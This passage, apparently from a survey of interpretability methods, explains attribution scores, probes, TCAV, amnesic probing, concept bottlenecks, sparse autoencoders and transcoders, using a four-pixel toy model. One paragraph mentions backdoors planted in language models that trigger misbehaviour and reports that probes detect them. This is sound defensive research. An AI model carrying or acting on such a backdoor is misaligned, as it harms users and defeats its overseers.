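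Some concepts don't fit into any one segment. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* gives the example of a classifier that recognises doctors. An analyst may want to know whether the classifier relies on the person being a woman, but information about the person's gender can be spread over the whole picture.

Importance scores for language models can apply to units ranging from word fragments to whole documents. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to measure how much each earlier token influences the next prediction or the model's uncertainty about it. In token-removal tests, two of its methods significantly outperformed established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. These methods locate influential tokens more reliably, but they still give only one number per token. Liu and colleagues used the scores to reveal implicit political biases,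 but the researchers themselves had to recognise the pattern in the highlighted words as political.

Scores for longer passages can contain the same information in less detail. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) computes the influence of one sentence on another by averaging the scores between their tokens, which makes the result easier to read. In *TokenShapley*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) returned to scoring individual tokens because sentence scores are too coarse to show where a particular number, year or name in an answer came from.

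Two other methods for language models are presented as concept-based. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025) scores parts of a prompt by their effect on the meaning of the response, regardless of its exact wording. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) defines sentences as "concepts". But most sentences occur in only one text, so they are not concepts in the sense used here.

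Both methods need a way to tell when two different pieces of text have similar meanings, which importance scores do not provide. The energy-based method uses a separate pre-trained network that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a surrogate trained to identify which prompts and responses belong together. The surrogate learns from the language model's outputs, so the resulting representation may not match the one inside the model.

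### Interactions between features

An interaction score measures what two features do together beyond what each does alone. For x1 and x3 on the left line, it is the output with both pixels lit, minus the outputs with only one of them lit, plus the output with neither:

1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1

A model that outputs half the sum of the four pixels has the same output and integrated-gradients scores as f on the left line, but its interaction score for x1 and x3 is 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 0 = 0.

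The interaction score does not distinguish f from g on the left line, where both have an interaction of 1 between x1 and x3. It does distinguish them on the fully lit image, where f also has an interaction of 1 between x2 and x4. A person who saw these two pairs could probably work out that f detects columns. That person would have only six pairs to check with four pixels, but about 1.26 billion in an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

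Looking at pairs of inputs may not be enough, either. Yeh and colleagues describe a model that takes any number of on/off inputs and whose output depends on whether an odd number of them are on. If each input is on or off at random, knowing all but one of them predicts the output no better than guessing, so an analyst who looked only at smaller groups of inputs would find nothing. Even a complete list of interactions consists of groups of pixels. Recognising that two groups are instances of the same concept requires a notion of similarity. A person can judge similarity by eye, or an analyst can look for it in the model's activations.

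### Features that are already concepts

The objection is weakest for tabular data. A column such as "income" means the same thing for every customer, so its score already refers to a concept, and the analyst doesn't need representation analysis to find one. If a bank's model rejects an applicant mainly because of income, a SHAP score for income can be a high-level explanation.

How much an importance score explains depends on the columns in the data. A high score for a postcode doesn't show whether the model used it as a sign of wealth, ethnicity or distance from a bank branch. A loan officer might also think of an applicant as "overstretched", a concept that combines income, debt and rent in the same way that a vertical line combines pixels.

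Yeh and colleagues point out that any feature-importance method can explain a model in terms of concepts if the analyst treats the concepts as its features. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) do this for images in *Contrastive Concept Importance*. They approximate the activations in a late layer of a network as a mixture of ten directions for each class, then apply integrated gradients to the amount of each direction, using a baseline where every amount is zero. They use the resulting scores to explain why the network prefers one class to another, such as beagle to English foxhound.

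One of the ten beagle directions favoured the foxhound. Across 202 pairs of classes, removing the two directions that Visser and colleagues ranked highest changed the network's preference more than removing two at random. They caution against relying on the exact size of the scores, because the mixture does not fully reproduce the activations.

The formula is the same as for pixels, and only the representation differs. The directions are numbered rather than named, so a reader learns what "concept 2" is by looking at sample pieces of images. Fel argues that concept-extraction methods in general first find the concepts and then implicitly use feature attribution to score them.

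Engineers can also build the concepts into a model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model in which each output token's score is the exact sum of contributions from known concepts, unknown concepts and a remainder. A reader can therefore see which known concepts raised the score and how much of it they leave unexplained. But somebody has to supply the known concepts during training, so engineers cannot add the method to an existing model.

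### Concept relevance propagation

Concept relevance propagation (CRP) is a post hoc attempt to provide the "where" and the "what" together for a single image. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, based it on an older importance method, layer-wise relevance propagation. The older method starts with the output and passes it backwards through the network as "relevance". Each unit j divides its relevance Rⱼ among the inputs that fed it:

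Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of input i to unit j (its value times the weight), and zⱼ is the sum of these contributions. At the input layer, each pixel's score is the sum of what it received from the layer above.

CRP changes one step: in a chosen layer, the analyst keeps the relevance of selected units and sets the rest to zero before propagating relevance down to the pixels. This produces a separate heatmap for the part of the output that passed through those units. To learn what the units respond to, the analyst searches a dataset for the images in which those units received the most relevance, and crops each image to the relevant part.

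In an image network, the copies of one filter at different positions form a channel, and Achtibat and colleagues select whole channels. We can treat the hidden units h1 and h2 as one channel, because both detect two lit pixels, one above the other. All the relevance for the left line and for the right line then passes through this channel, so the two explanations share it. The images with the most relevance in this channel all have a complete column, some on the left and some on the right. For g, they all have a complete left column. Someone comparing these sets of images can tell "vertical line" from "left column".

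CRP does this by combining all three kinds of explanation, though a person still has to name the concept. The heatmap is importance-based, the channel is part of the model's representation, and the cropped images are examples.

Achtibat and colleagues examined an image of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker. An ordinary heatmap highlighted the bird's head, especially its black eye and red stripe, without showing whether colour or shape mattered. Heatmaps highlighted the head or upper body of almost every bird they examined, whatever the species. With CRP, they found channels they named "red spot", "black eyes" and "dots", and the dotted texture contributed most. They acknowledge that these names come from their "subjective understanding" of the example images.

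Achtibat and colleagues show it is doubtful that each channel stands for exactly one concept, although they assume this for convenience because it makes the method easiest to interpret. One channel helped a network recognise safes by responding to a watermark printed across many of the photographs, but it also responded to a puma's whiskers and to spider webs. Conversely, several channels responded to buttons and keys, but the network used them differently to distinguish laptops from remote controls. Giving each of these channels a single name would therefore misdescribe the network.

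Achtibat and colleagues also compared CRP with four ordinary heatmap methods in a user study with 25 online participants per method. They trained one network to use a black border around the image and another to ignore it, and asked participants whether the border had affected the prediction.

| Method | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
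| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Participants with integrated-gradients maps did worst but reported the highest confidence, about 77%. Those with CRP found their explanations the least clear, possibly because there was more to take in. The advantage in accuracy is large for groups of this size, but the question named the border, so participants only had to confirm a concept someone else already suspected.

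## Testing for concepts the analyst supplies

An analyst who suspects that a network detects a concept, such as vertical lines or chest drains, can name the concept first and then look for it in the activations. In concept relevance propagation, a person instead looks at example images for a channel and then names it. If the analyst finds that the activations encode the concept, they still have to test whether the output depends on it.

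### Probes and control tasks

To train a probe, an analyst collects inputs labelled for a property, runs them through the model, and records one layer's activations h for each input. A linear probe predicts the label as

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

Training sets the probe's weights W and constants b, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The function g turns the resulting numbers into a probability for each label. The analyst then measures the probe's accuracy on new inputs and compares it with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

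A probe can score well because the activations contain the property in readable form, or because the probe itself learned the task, for example by memorising which words are usually nouns. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell these apart. Their probes used the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018, to assign one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word in English text. In the matching control task, every distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising words. The paper defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

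| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on the real tags and learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones, so its accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps probes predict both real and random tags.

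If that is right, a good score on random tags comes partly from the activations, so the control doesn't fully isolate what the probe itself learns. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection. Its own probe reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another of the paper's tests had pointed to the opposite conclusion. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove that the probe learned the task on its own rather than extracting information already in the activations.

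Researchers can also design a control to test for a specific shortcut that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on two language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes predict whether an internal state from a chain of written reasoning will work when an analyst copies it into another run. States from early in the chain work more often, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. To test for this, one of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average AUC margin of 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen.

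A failed probe is weak evidence too, because a more flexible one might succeed. Barez and colleagues describe an alternative by Elena Voita and Ivan Titov, who score probes on both accuracy and complexity to measure how easily a probe can extract a property.

### Labelling single units

Network dissection starts with one unit and searches a list of concepts for the best label. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced it for image networks, with a list that covers objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours. The procedure has four steps:

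1. Run the network on images in which people have outlined every listed concept.
2. Enlarge the unit's activation map to the size of the image and keep only the positions where the unit is most active, for instance its top 0.5% over the whole dataset.
3. For each concept, divide the number of positions that belong to both the unit's region and the concept's region by the number that belong to at least one of them. This is the overlap, or intersection over union.
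4. Give the unit the label with the highest overlap.

In the four-pixel model, the overlap can be computed over whole images instead of positions. The unit h1 is active on the four images with a complete left column. Seven of the sixteen possible images have a complete left or right column, so the overlap with "vertical line" is 4/7, or 0.57. The overlap with "horizontal line" (a complete row) is 3/8. If the list contains only these two concepts, h1 gets the label "vertical line", even though "left column", which is not on the list, would have an overlap of 1.

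*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) reports the same problem in a network trained to recognise scenes. Dissection labelled one unit "bullring", with an overlap of 0.05. Mu and Andreas then allowed formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. The best ten-part formula for this unit had an overlap of 0.17. It included volleyball courts, tennis courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields, so the unit apparently responds to sports fields in general. Another unit, whose formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", detects vertical rails, for which the dataset has no label.

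Across the layer's 512 units, the average overlap was 0.059 with single labels and 0.099 with ten-part formulas. Even the ten-part formulas leave most of a typical unit's activity unexplained. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts.

It is therefore doubtful that single units are the right place to look for concepts. A longer paper on the method, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), found that units were significantly more interpretable than they would be if the choice of axes in activation space were arbitrary. But *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes work by Ruth Fong and a colleague in which a linear combination of units represented a concept better than any single unit did. Both findings can be true, because an arbitrary combination of units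 may be worse than a single unit while one fitted to the concept is better.

### TCAV step by step

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) uses a fitted combination of this kind and then asks whether the output is sensitive to it. Kim and colleagues proposed the following procedure:

1. Collect examples of the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of random images. A few dozen examples can be enough, and they need not come from the training data.
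2. Run both sets through the network and fit a linear classifier that separates their activations in one layer. The concept activation vector v has length 1, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, and points towards the concept's examples.
3. For each image of a class, such as zebras, compute the directional derivative S = ∇f · v. Here ∇f contains the gradients of the class score with respect to the layer's activations. S is the rate at which the score rises as the activations move a tiny distance along v.
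4. Report the share of the class's images for which S is positive. This is the TCAV score.
5. Repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random images, and test whether the scores differ reliably from 0.5.

The last step is necessary because a classifier will produce a vector for any set of images, even a random one. A TCAV score of 0.9 for "striped" means that a small move towards stripes would raise the zebra score for 90% of zebra images, not that stripes account for 90% of the score.

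In the four-pixel model, the hidden values (h1, h2) are (1, 0) for the left line, (0, 1) for the right line, and (0, 0) for the horizontal and diagonal images. The linear boundary with the widest margin between the two lines and the rest is h1 + h2 = 1/2. The "vertical line" vector is therefore (1, 1)/√2. Since f = h1 + h2, the gradient of the output is (1, 1) everywhere in the hidden layer, and

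S = (1 × 1 + 1 × 1)/√2 = √2

on both lines. The derivative is positive for both, so the TCAV score is 1.

Now suppose the analyst asks about the side. The vector (1, −1)/√2 separates left from right perfectly, because the left line lies at +1/√2 along it and the right line at −1/√2. Kim and colleagues call a vector fitted between two concepts like this a relative CAV. Its derivative is

S = (1 × 1 − 1 × 1)/√2 = 0

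The model encodes which side of the line an input is on but does not use this. A probe for the side would be 100% accurate, but that accuracy would not show that the output doesn't depend on the side.

The model g, which outputs h1 alone, had the same importance map as f for the left line. Its gradient in the hidden layer is (1, 0).

| Concept vector | S for f | S for g |
|---|---|---|
| "Vertical line", (1, 1)/√2 | √2 | 1/√2 |
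| "Left rather than right", (1, −1)/√2 | 0 | 1/√2 |

The side vector distinguishes the two models, which the map could not do. But the TCAV score for "vertical line" is 1 for both, even though g does not respond to a right line. g still scores 1 because any direction that contains some of h1 raises its output. Yeh and colleagues state that, in general, a TCAV score shows whether a concept is related to the output but not whether it fully accounts for the output.

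The TCAV score counts only positive derivatives, so it also fails to distinguish a concept that has no effect from one that lowers the output. For f, the unused side scores 0, and so would a concept that lowered the output on every image. Both scores are far from 0.5, so the significance test could flag either. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) uses a version of the score that averages the derivatives, which gives 0 for the unused side and a negative value for the concept that lowers the output. The average would also be close to 0 for a concept with a tiny positive effect on every image, whose ordinary score would be 1.

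### Removing what a probe can read

A derivative covers only tiny changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, instead removed a property from the activations and measured what happened to the model's predictions. For a single direction v of length 1, the altered activations are

h̃ = h − (h · v)v

Removing the side direction moves both lines to (1/2, 1/2). No probe can then tell them apart, but the output is still 1 for both. Removing the "vertical line" direction moves them to (1/2, −1/2) and (−1/2, 1/2), and the output falls to 0 for both.

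Elazar and colleagues studied BERT, a 2018 language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it used, and trained another on what was left, repeating this until a new probe did barely better than guessing. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table shows their results when BERT's input included the word it had to predict.

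| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.00% (11.44%) | 94.12% | 7.05% | 12.31% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.34% (31.76%) | 94.12% | 61.92% | 89.65% |
| Type of named entity | 93.53% (86.09%) | 94.00% | 83.14% | 92.56% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12% (59.25%) | 94.00% | 94.21% | 93.75% |

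A probe can detect where a phrase starts fairly well, but removing that information did not hurt BERT's performance. Part of speech gives the clearest evidence of use, since removing it lowered performance by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by less than five. The result for grammatical relations is much weaker evidence than it appears, because the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and removing that many at random did nearly the same damage. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the effect of removal, although six is a small number for such a test.

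The phrase result also depends on the task. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase starts lowered word-prediction accuracy from 57.71% to 56.89%, and removing information about phrase ends lowered it to 56.19%. Random removal left it at 57.46% and 57.27%, respectively. BERT therefore seems to make slight use of phrase boundaries to predict hidden words. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that earlier layers may have used this information before it was removed.

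Barez and colleagues warn that if removal changes nothing, the model may hold the same information in another form, and if it changes a lot, the procedure may also have damaged other concepts. They describe activation patching as a complementary test, in which the analyst copies the probe's component from an input that has the property into one that lacks it. In the four-pixel model, copying the left line's "vertical line" component, (1/2, 1/2), into the diagonal's hidden values raises the output from 0 to 1. Copying its side component, (1/2, −1/2), leaves the output at 0.

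Some uses of probes do not require evidence of this kind. A backdoor planted in a language model makes the model misbehave when a trigger appears. Barez and colleagues report that linear probes predicted whether such a backdoor was active with an AUC above 0.99. A probe this accurate is useful as an alarm even if nobody knows how the model uses the information. It is only a starting point for an explanation, however, and Barez and colleagues recommend probes mainly for generating hypotheses that an intervention can test.

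### Examples, layers and correlated concepts

A concept vector represents whatever separates the examples from the counterexamples, which may not be what the analyst had in mind. If all the examples of "vertical line" were left lines and the counterexamples had no complete column, the fitted vector would be (1, 0). It would represent "left column" rather than "vertical line", but the TCAV score for f would still be 1. The choice of counterexamples can also make a linear probe fail. An analyst might include the fully lit image among them because it doesn't look like a line. Its hidden values are (1, 1), and no straight boundary separates (1, 0) and (0, 1) from (0, 0) and (1, 1). A probe with a hidden layer could still succeed.

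Kim and colleagues fitted a vector to pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three closest matches were pinstripes. Kim and colleagues offer this as evidence that such vectors align with concepts and can reveal biases in the examples used to fit them, but the result also suggests that the "CEO" vector partly represents suits.

The result also depends on which layer the analyst tests. A linear classifier can separate the two vertical lines from the two horizontal ones in the hidden layer, but not in the pixels, because both pairs have the same average image. The side can be read from the pixels and the hidden layer but not from the output, which is 1 for both lines. An analyst who tested only one layer could therefore conclude that the model encodes the line, the side, or both.

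Correlated concepts tend to have similar vectors. Kim and colleagues expect this for related concepts such as brown and black hair, and recommend relative vectors for comparing them. Correlation is a bigger problem when the analyst wants to know which of two concepts the network relies on. For example, chest drains and pneumothorax often appear in the same X-rays. A "chest drain" vector fitted to such images probably points partly towards pneumothorax, so a positive derivative along it would not show that the network relies on drains. Using examples and counterexamples with the same proportion of pneumothorax would make the test fairer.

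### Concept bottleneck models

Analysts can avoid the question of whether a model uses a concept by building a model that must compute its output from named concepts. In a concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, one layer has a single unit for each concept. The network predicts the concepts from the input, and a final classifier uses only those predictions. The chest X-ray model with 11 named concepts described earlier has this design. The main drawback, as Lee and colleagues point out, is that the training data must include labels for the concepts as well as for the task.

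The four-pixel model has this form if we name its hidden units "left column" and "right column". A user who disagreed with the value of one of these concepts could change it and recompute the output.

This transparency depends on each unit containing only what its name implies. Suppose a bottleneck has the single concept "vertical line", with a value between 0 and 1, and the task is to tell lines on the left from lines on the right. The concept alone doesn't help with this task. But if the designers train both stages together, the network could learn to output 0.9 for left lines and 0.8 for right ones. Both values mean that a line is present, and the final classifier can use the difference to identify the side. This is called leakage, and it would make task accuracy high even though the stated reason would be the same for opposite answers. In this example, rounding the concept to 0 or 1 before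 the final stage would stop the leakage but also remove the accuracy gained from it.

Some designers deliberately accept leakage. Barez and colleagues describe concept embedding models, which give the bottleneck extra capacity. The extra capacity recovers accuracy that a short list of concepts would lose, but it also lets information without a readable meaning reach the classifier.

The post-hoc version of the concept bottleneck model requires no concept labels for the training images. The analyst fits a vector for each concept, using around 100 images with the concept and as many without it, and then trains a linear classifier on how far an image's activations extend along each vector. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, built a benchmark for these models from photographs of birds in which people had marked the visible features. One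 metric measures how many of the top-ranked concepts are in the picture. Another measures whether the part of the image that activates a concept is where the concept should be. In many cases, even the concepts ranked most important were missing from the image. When they were present, the highlighted region often covered the whole bird or the wrong part of it. Aysel and colleagues attribute this partly to natural correlations between concepts.

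The first metric may be too strict. It ranks concepts by their weight times their value, so a concept with a negative weight and a negative value counts in favour of the class. The absence of a red crown can be a good reason to rule out a red-crowned species, but "red crown" would count as an error under this metric. This objection does not apply to the location failures.

The benchmark also compares explanations with what people see, so it cannot show whether the classifier uses a concept. Barez and colleagues list three other benchmarks, RAVEL, MIB and AxBench, that evaluate the causal and behavioural properties of learned representations.

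### Which concepts are necessary or sufficient

Testing one concept at a time can miss concepts that substitute for each other. The fully lit image has hidden values (1, 1) and an output of 2. If an output of at least 1 counts as a detection, the image is still detected after erasing either "left column" or "right column", because the other column is enough. An analyst who ran only these two tests would wrongly conclude that neither column mattered.

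Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, search for sets of concepts instead. An abductive explanation is a minimal set that preserves the prediction when the analyst erases every other concept. The fully lit image has two, {left column} and {right column}. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set that changes the prediction when erased. The same image has only one, {left column, right column}.

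Canizales and colleagues get their vectors by passing captions through CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space, so they need no labelled images. In tests on three image classifiers, a few short explanations covered a large majority of the images with a given behaviour. For some pictures of ships, "harbour" alone was enough, which suggests that the classifier could rely on the surroundings.

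The number of possible sets doubles with every added concept. To keep the search manageable, the method assumes that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original one. The paper gives empirical support for this assumption, but it could fail for a concept that counts against the prediction. Canizales and colleagues also acknowledge that erasing one concept can change the strength of others, so correlated concepts remain a problem.

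*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) changes the concept in the input rather than in the activations. This requires a procedure that turns a list of concepts into an input, and a causal model of how the concepts affect each other. The main measure, the probability of sufficiency, is the probability that making the concept present would have made the output positive, in cases where the concept is absent and the output is negative.

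Suppose the intervention adds a vertical line to images with no complete column, on the left or the right with equal probability. The output of f becomes positive every time, so its probability of sufficiency is 1. For g it is 1/2, because g detects only left lines. This measure therefore distinguishes two models that had the same TCAV score for "vertical line". But if the intervention always added the line on the left, g would also get 1. For this reason, Bjøru and colleagues insist that an explanation holds only under its assumptions about the vocabulary and the causal model. When the causal model is only partly known, their method gives a range of probabilities. Their demonstration on celebrity photographs is a proof of concept.

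### Concepts missing from the list

All these methods test only concepts that someone has thought of. Yeh and colleagues describe a completeness score that estimates how much a list leaves out:

completeness = (accuracy from the concept scores alone − chance) / (accuracy of the model − chance)

The first accuracy is the best that any decoder can achieve when it is given only how strongly each concept is present. Leaving out one concept can greatly reduce completeness. For the earlier model that detects whether an odd number of inputs are on, a list of all the inputs has a completeness of 1, and removing any one of them reduces it to 0.

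A high completeness score does not show that the model uses the listed concepts. In the four-pixel model, the side score is +1/√2 for the three images with only the left column complete, −1/√2 for the three with only the right complete, and 0 for the other ten. A decoder given only the side score can therefore detect whether an image contains a complete column in 15 of the 16 cases, failing only on the fully lit image. With chance accuracy at 1/2, the completeness of "side" is (15/16 − 1/2)/(1 − 1/2) = 7/8, although the derivative along it is 0.

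The analyst can tell from a low score that something is missing, but not what it is. Longer lists help somewhat. Lee and colleagues describe a version of network dissection that uses CLIP to match units with 20,000 common English words, without outlined images. But a list of single words still has no entry for "vertical rails". Finding such a concept requires a method that extracts features before anyone has named them, such as a sparse autoencoder.

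## Finding features the analyst did not name

To find concepts that nobody has listed, an analyst can extract directions from the activations without labels, measure how much the output depends on each direction, and only then work out what each one represents. Success at one step does not guarantee success at the others.

### Concept extraction in image networks

Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues automated most of this work in 2019 with ACE (automatic concept-based explanations). ACE cuts images of one class, such as buses, into segments of several sizes, runs the segments through the network, and groups those that produce similar activations. One group might show wheels and another windows. ACE then computes a TCAV score for each group, and a person names the groups by looking at the segments.

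In ACE, each segment belongs to at most one group, even if it shows both grass and fur. CRAFT, which Fel presents in his thesis, allows mixtures by approximating the activations for each image crop as a sum of a few directions, each with a weight of zero or more. To find out how important a direction is, CRAFT varies its weight and measures the change in the output.

Fel shows that such methods extract concepts by solving versions of one problem, dictionary learning. Given many activation vectors h, they look for a set of directions d₁ to dₘ (the dictionary) and weights z for each input such that

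h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The methods differ in the weights and directions they allow. Grouping, as in ACE, sets one weight to 1 and the rest to 0. CRAFT forbids negative weights. Principal component analysis (PCA), a much older method, subtracts the average activation and then picks perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. None of these rules uses the model's output, so the analyst has to measure importance separately.

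For the naming step, Fel also developed MACO, which generates pictures that illustrate a concept. Readers can look at these as well as crops of real photographs.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are the most common form of dictionary learning for language models. They rest on the superposition hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has units, with each feature having its own direction and only a few active at a time. The dictionary therefore has to be larger than the layer. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 features for a layer of 2,304 units in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

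An autoencoder has two parts and a loss that training minimises:

Encoder: z = max(0, Wₑh + bₑ)

Decoder: ĥ = W_d z + b_d

Loss: ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zⱼ

The encoder turns the activations h into feature activations z, most of which are 0. The decoder multiplies each feature's activation by its direction (a column of W_d) and adds up the results to get ĥ, the reconstruction of h. The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty that grows with the sum of the feature activations. Designers usually fix the length of the directions, since training could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the directions to compensate.

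The penalty also makes active features weaker than they should be. Several newer designs avoid this. TopK keeps only the k strongest features for each input, BatchTopK keeps an average of k features per input across a batch, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. Barez and colleagues conclude that no design is best for every purpose.

In the four-pixel model, the hidden values are (1, 0) for the left line and (0, 1) for the right line. An autoencoder with two features can reconstruct both exactly by learning the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), which mean "left line" and "right line". A reader would still have to notice that both are vertical lines.

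Now suppose the autoencoder has one feature, with a direction of length 1, and its decoder adds no constants. If the feature is "left line", the autoencoder reconstructs the left line exactly and outputs zero for the right line, so the total squared error is 0 + 1 = 1. If the feature is "vertical line", with direction (1, 1)/√2, its activation is 1/√2 on both lines. Both reconstructions are (1/2, 1/2), with a squared error of 1/2 on each line, so the total is again 1.

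Both features give the same reconstruction error, but "left line" has a lower sparsity penalty. Its summed activation is 1, compared with 2/√2, or about 1.41, for "vertical line", so even a small penalty makes "left line" the better solution. "Right line" would be just as good, so the random values at the start of training determine whether the result is "left line" or "right line".

Other ways of learning a dictionary give different answers for the same two lines:

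| Method, limited to one direction | Direction found | Meaning | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping, with one group | (1/2, 1/2) | Vertical line | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder, small penalty | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | Left line, or right line | About 1 |
| PCA | (1, −1)/√2, measured from the average | Left rather than right | 0 |

PCA reconstructs the lines perfectly because the average already contains what they have in common. But the output of f does not change along the direction PCA finds. An autoencoder with constants in its decoder could learn this direction too. So a method can reconstruct the data well without finding the human concept, or even one that the model uses.

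Larger autoencoders have related problems. Barez and colleagues describe how a feature can split as the dictionary grows. A feature for "bank" might usefully split into features for investment banks and river banks, or less usefully become a detector for the word itself. A specific feature can also absorb part of a general one. A "starts with S" feature may stay inactive on "short" because a "short" feature is active. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10% to 50% of the features may almost never be active.

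The features also depend on the random values from which training starts. When researchers train the same autoencoder design on the same data from different starting values, often fewer than half of the features match, although the common and clear ones tend to recur. An analyst who finds a rare feature in one autoencoder should therefore check whether it appears in another before treating it as a property of the model being studied.

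### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network but not the calculation that produced them. In a language model, attention moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. Tracing features through an MLP is hard, according to Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, because a feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. The resulting circuit can be too large for the analyst to work with.

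A transcoder is a sparse network that imitates the MLP's calculation instead of reconstructing its input:

z = max(0, W_in h_in + b_in)

h_out ≈ W_out z + b_out

The four-pixel model already has this form. Its hidden unit h1 = max(0, x1 + x3 − 1) is a feature. The unit's input weights show what turns it on, and its output weight shows that it adds its value to f. An autoencoder trained on the hidden layer would find the "left line" feature but would not show that it is computed from x1 and x3.

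In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. Replacing every MLP in a language model with such features gives a replacement model. To analyse one prompt, researchers keep the original model's attention patterns and normalisation values fixed and add corrections for the remaining errors. Each feature's activation is then the sum of contributions from earlier features and inputs, apart from a threshold. These contributions are shown as arrows in an attribution graph. For the left line, the graph would have arrows labelled 1 from x1 and x3 to "left line", a threshold of 1 to subtract, and an arrow labelled 1 to the output.

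With the corrections, the replacement model can match the original exactly on that prompt. This match is weak evidence for the features because the corrections supply whatever the transcoder got wrong. Barez and colleagues report that without the corrections, the replacement for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only about 50% of prompts. Because the attention patterns are held fixed, the graph also cannot show why the model attended to one word rather than another.

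The computation required also limits the method. The number of parameters in cross-layer transcoders grows with the square of the number of layers in the model, and training a set of them for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 took about 3,844 hours of computation on H100 chips.

### Automatic labels

Naming tens of thousands of features by hand is impractical, so researchers usually have a language model do it. The model receives passages in which a feature is most active and writes a description. Researchers then test the description by having a language model use it to predict where the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) uses two such tests, both scored by AUC. In "detection", the language model picks out the passages that activate the feature. In "fuzzing", some words in each passage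 are marked, and the language model decides whether they are the words that activate the feature.

The result depends on the passages used for comparison. In the four-pixel model, a labeller who saw the four images that activate "left line" might call the feature "vertical line". This label would get a perfect score if none of the inactive test images had a complete right column. If the test used all sixteen images, the label would wrongly predict activity on three of the twelve inactive ones.

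A good score shows that the description predicts when a feature is active, but not that the output depends on the feature or that another dictionary would contain it.

### Decoding activations into words

Other methods translate activations into words without learning a dictionary first. The oldest common one, the logit lens, takes activations from the middle of a language model and applies the final step by which the model turns its last activations into scores for tokens. This often gives nonsense in early layers because they represent information differently. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for the difference with the Jacobian lens:

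J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Jh))

J contains the average effect, over 1,000 prompts, of a tiny change in the activations h on the final activations at the same and later positions. W_U is the matrix the model uses to score tokens, norm rescales the activations, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. The words come from the model's vocabulary, so nobody has to label the directions.

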